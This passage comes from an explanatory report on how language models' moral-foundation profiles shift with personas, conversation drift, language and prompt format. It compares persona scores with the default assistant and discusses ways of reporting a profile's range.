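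None of this shows that the assistant's moral scores are special. Lu and colleagues did not use a moral questionnaire, so it is unknown whether, for example, purity scores rise as a model moves away from the assistant end. They also note that none of their three models was a frontier model. The main direction depends partly on the list of roles, and a list with fewer fantastical characters and more ordinary occupations might have produced a different one.

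### How easily models leave the default

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona. People can deliberately move a model away from it with a system prompt, but ordinary conversation can also have that effect. The researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models they tested stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing help, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own awareness.

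The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. A moral profile based on single questions in new conversations therefore describes the model under conditions that favor the assistant persona, and may not describe it an hour into a conversation about a bereavement.

Long coding sessions can also cause drift, and in more advanced models. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organizations as coding agents on long tasks. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The drift mainly affected how the models identified themselves and their writing style, and a single "anchor" largely restored the assistant's style. Neither Lu and colleagues nor *ContextEcho* measured whether moral ratings also drift.

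The default also differs between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, calculated a separate Assistant Axis for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages. The Spanish axis was the most similar to the English one, with a cosine similarity of 0.911, and the Swahili axis was the least similar, at 0.378. Two separate calculations of the same language's axis had a similarity of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, so random error explains little of the difference between the two languages.

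The default states in the other 30 languages were also further from the assistant end of the English axis than the English default was, especially in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not measure moral views or have people check their machine translations. Still, their results make it risky to treat a profile measured in English as the model's default in every language.

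### Is there a stable profile to measure?

Some researchers draw the stronger conclusion that a model has no stable profile. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, argue that every prompt induces a perspective, so nobody can question a model from a neutral position. They use "perspective" more broadly than "character", so that even computer code written by thousands of people or an automatically generated log file has one.

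To test this, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a questionnaire about ten personal values, such as benevolence, power and tradition. Before each question or around it, they placed material that had nothing to do with values:

- a short conversation about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke
- the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article about a type of music, such as jazz or gospel
- the formatting of a chat, a configuration file, a LaTeX document, or Python or C++ code

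The conversations and the formats significantly changed the scores for all ten values, and the music paragraphs changed all but power. For instance, presenting the questions as C++ code instead of a chat lowered benevolence. Many of the changes were larger than those psychologists have recorded in people over eight years of early adulthood. Kovač and colleagues conclude that the values a model expresses in one context are weak evidence of those it would express in another.

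The method of questioning also affects the results. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave models questions from the World Values Survey. How closely their answers matched people's depended on whether the models reasoned before answering and whether the researcher took the most likely answer or sampled several. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) considers scores unreliable if the answers change drastically when a question is altered but keeps its meaning. Default moral profiles often do badly by this standard, for example when researchers reverse the answer labels.

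Still, there is something to measure, because the general pattern is fairly stable even though the exact scores are not. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and Huang and colleagues found that rewording their prompts moderately affected how newer models rated their own values but hardly affected which actions they chose. Some of the instability may therefore come from the questionnaires. Most models also favor care and fairness over the binding foundations, both on the questionnaire and in judgments of short scenes.

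Even a stable profile would not settle whether a model has values underneath its roles. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares this problem with one in economics. Economists who ask people what they would pay for something with no market price have no true answer to check against, but they can check whether the answers change as theory predicts. In a scope test, for example, people should value a larger good at least as much as a smaller one it contains. A moral version might check whether a model judges cruelty to a hundred animals at least as harshly as cruelty to one of them.

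Failing such tests would give researchers a reason to suspect a "cognitive phantom" rather than interpret a model's ratings as values, but a model could pass them and still be playing a coherent character. Costa and Vicente avoid the issue by using the questionnaire only to study how a model represents personas, not to assess its morality. They interpret even the no-persona profile this way, and took its flattening after training on insecure code as a sign that the default assistant itself had broken down.

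### How far three personas are from the default

Costa and colleagues compared the average default profile of their 15 models with three of their 100 personas. They chose these three because they changed the scores a lot and in different directions, so they show how far a persona can move a profile, not how far a typical one does. None of the descriptions mentions a moral principle:

- Persona 25 is a traditionalist who firmly believes that people should celebrate Christmas only in December.
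- Persona 75 belongs to ultrAslan, a group of hardcore fans of the Turkish football club Galatasaray.
- Persona 86 is a skeptical statistician who worries about misinterpreting the results of dimensionality reduction, a technique for simplifying data.

The table gives their scores, averaged over the models. The last two columns, calculated for this report from those scores, compare each persona with the average default. Distance is the sum of absolute differences, and similarity is the standardized cosine.

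| Profile | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average default | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 | – | – |
| Traditionalist | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 | 6.80 | −0.65 |
| Football fan | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 | 4.18 | 0.61 |
| Statistician | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 | 4.84 | 0.99 |

The traditionalist's five differences are 0.09, 0.80, 1.43, 2.03 and 2.45, which total 6.80. Authority and purity account for two-thirds of this. The persona's purity score is also 1.4 points above that of the American conservatives Iyer and colleagues surveyed. An opinion about the Christmas season hardly justifies such a high score, so the models were probably responding to the word "traditionalist".

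The statistician's scores are further from the default's than the football fan's are, but they follow almost exactly the default's pattern. All five are between 0.90 and 1.20 points lower, so this persona is better described as having the same moral priorities and giving lower ratings than as having different priorities. The football fan differs from the default mostly in loyalty, scoring 2.21 points higher.

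The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of persona. With no persona, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Nano differ by 0.40 on care, 0.60 on fairness, 2.23 on loyalty, 1.53 on authority and 2.54 on purity. These differences add up to a distance of 7.30, more than the distance between the traditionalist persona and the average default. Chatbots therefore don't all share one default profile, even within the same company.

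This comparison makes the differences between models look larger relative to the effects of personas, though, because these two models are the furthest apart of the 14 with usable default profiles, and because averaging over models can shrink the personas' distances. Measuring everything from the average default is fairer. The 14 models are 2.1 away from it on average, and the furthest, GPT-4.1 Nano, is 4.0 away, while all three personas are more than 4.0 away. An unusual persona can therefore change a profile more than switching from a typical model to an unusual one.

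### Ways of reporting a profile

The simplest option is to report one default profile per model. This shows how the model rates the items when the prompt contains little else, and it makes models easy to compare. But it doesn't show how much the scores depend on that prompt, or what happens to them when an operator assigns a role. A reader who sees only GPT-4.1's purity score of 0.98 can't tell whether the model would give similar ratings when told to act as a priest.

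Researchers can instead average the scores over many personas. The average describes how a model answers for those characters, which is useful if they resemble the roles people will assign. But it does not estimate the default, as Lee and colleagues' results suggest. The gap between GPT-4o's care and fairness scores and its binding scores was smaller under their random personas than by default.

An average profile can also be unlike any of the personas that went into it. Averaging the traditionalist and the statistician gives 3.56 on care, 3.56 on fairness, 2.80 on loyalty, 3.11 on authority and 2.71 on purity. This profile's distance from that of American moderates is 1.4, compared with 6.4 for the traditionalist and 3.8 for the statistician.

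A third approach is to report the default together with the range of scores the model gives in other roles. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi did this for political views in *POW* (2025). They had models write a short essay on each proposition in the Political Compass Test, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how far each essay agreed with the proposition. Each model wrote the essays once with no role and again in each of eight extreme roles, such as an authoritarian on the economic left. The researchers then calculated the share of the political map enclosed by each model's positions.

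A model's default score does not show how widely its positions can vary. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 both had defaults very close to the center of the map, but GPT-4's positions covered 45.1 percent of the map and DeepSeek-V2's only 5.6 percent. Across the 27 models listed, the share ranged from 0.3 percent for Claude 2.1 to 67.5 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A small share could mean either that a model refuses to argue for some views or that it imitates them badly.

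A report on moral foundations could likewise give, for each foundation, the default score and the range that contains the middle 80 percent of persona scores. A default purity score of 1.0 would be in the middle of the range if most personas scored between 0.5 and 1.5, but at the bottom if most scored between 1 and 4. The range would still depend on which personas the researchers chose, and a wide range would not prove that the model plays them well.

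Variation across neutral system prompts needs a separate range from variation across personas, because combining them would hide how uncertain the default is. If "You are a helpful assistant" and an empty system prompt give purity scores of 1.0 and 1.8, the default is uncertain by 0.8 points, and a persona that raises purity by half a point has no clear effect. Costa and colleagues have published every model's ratings for each persona and item, so anyone can calculate the persona ranges for their 15 models. The ranges for neutral prompts would require new tests.
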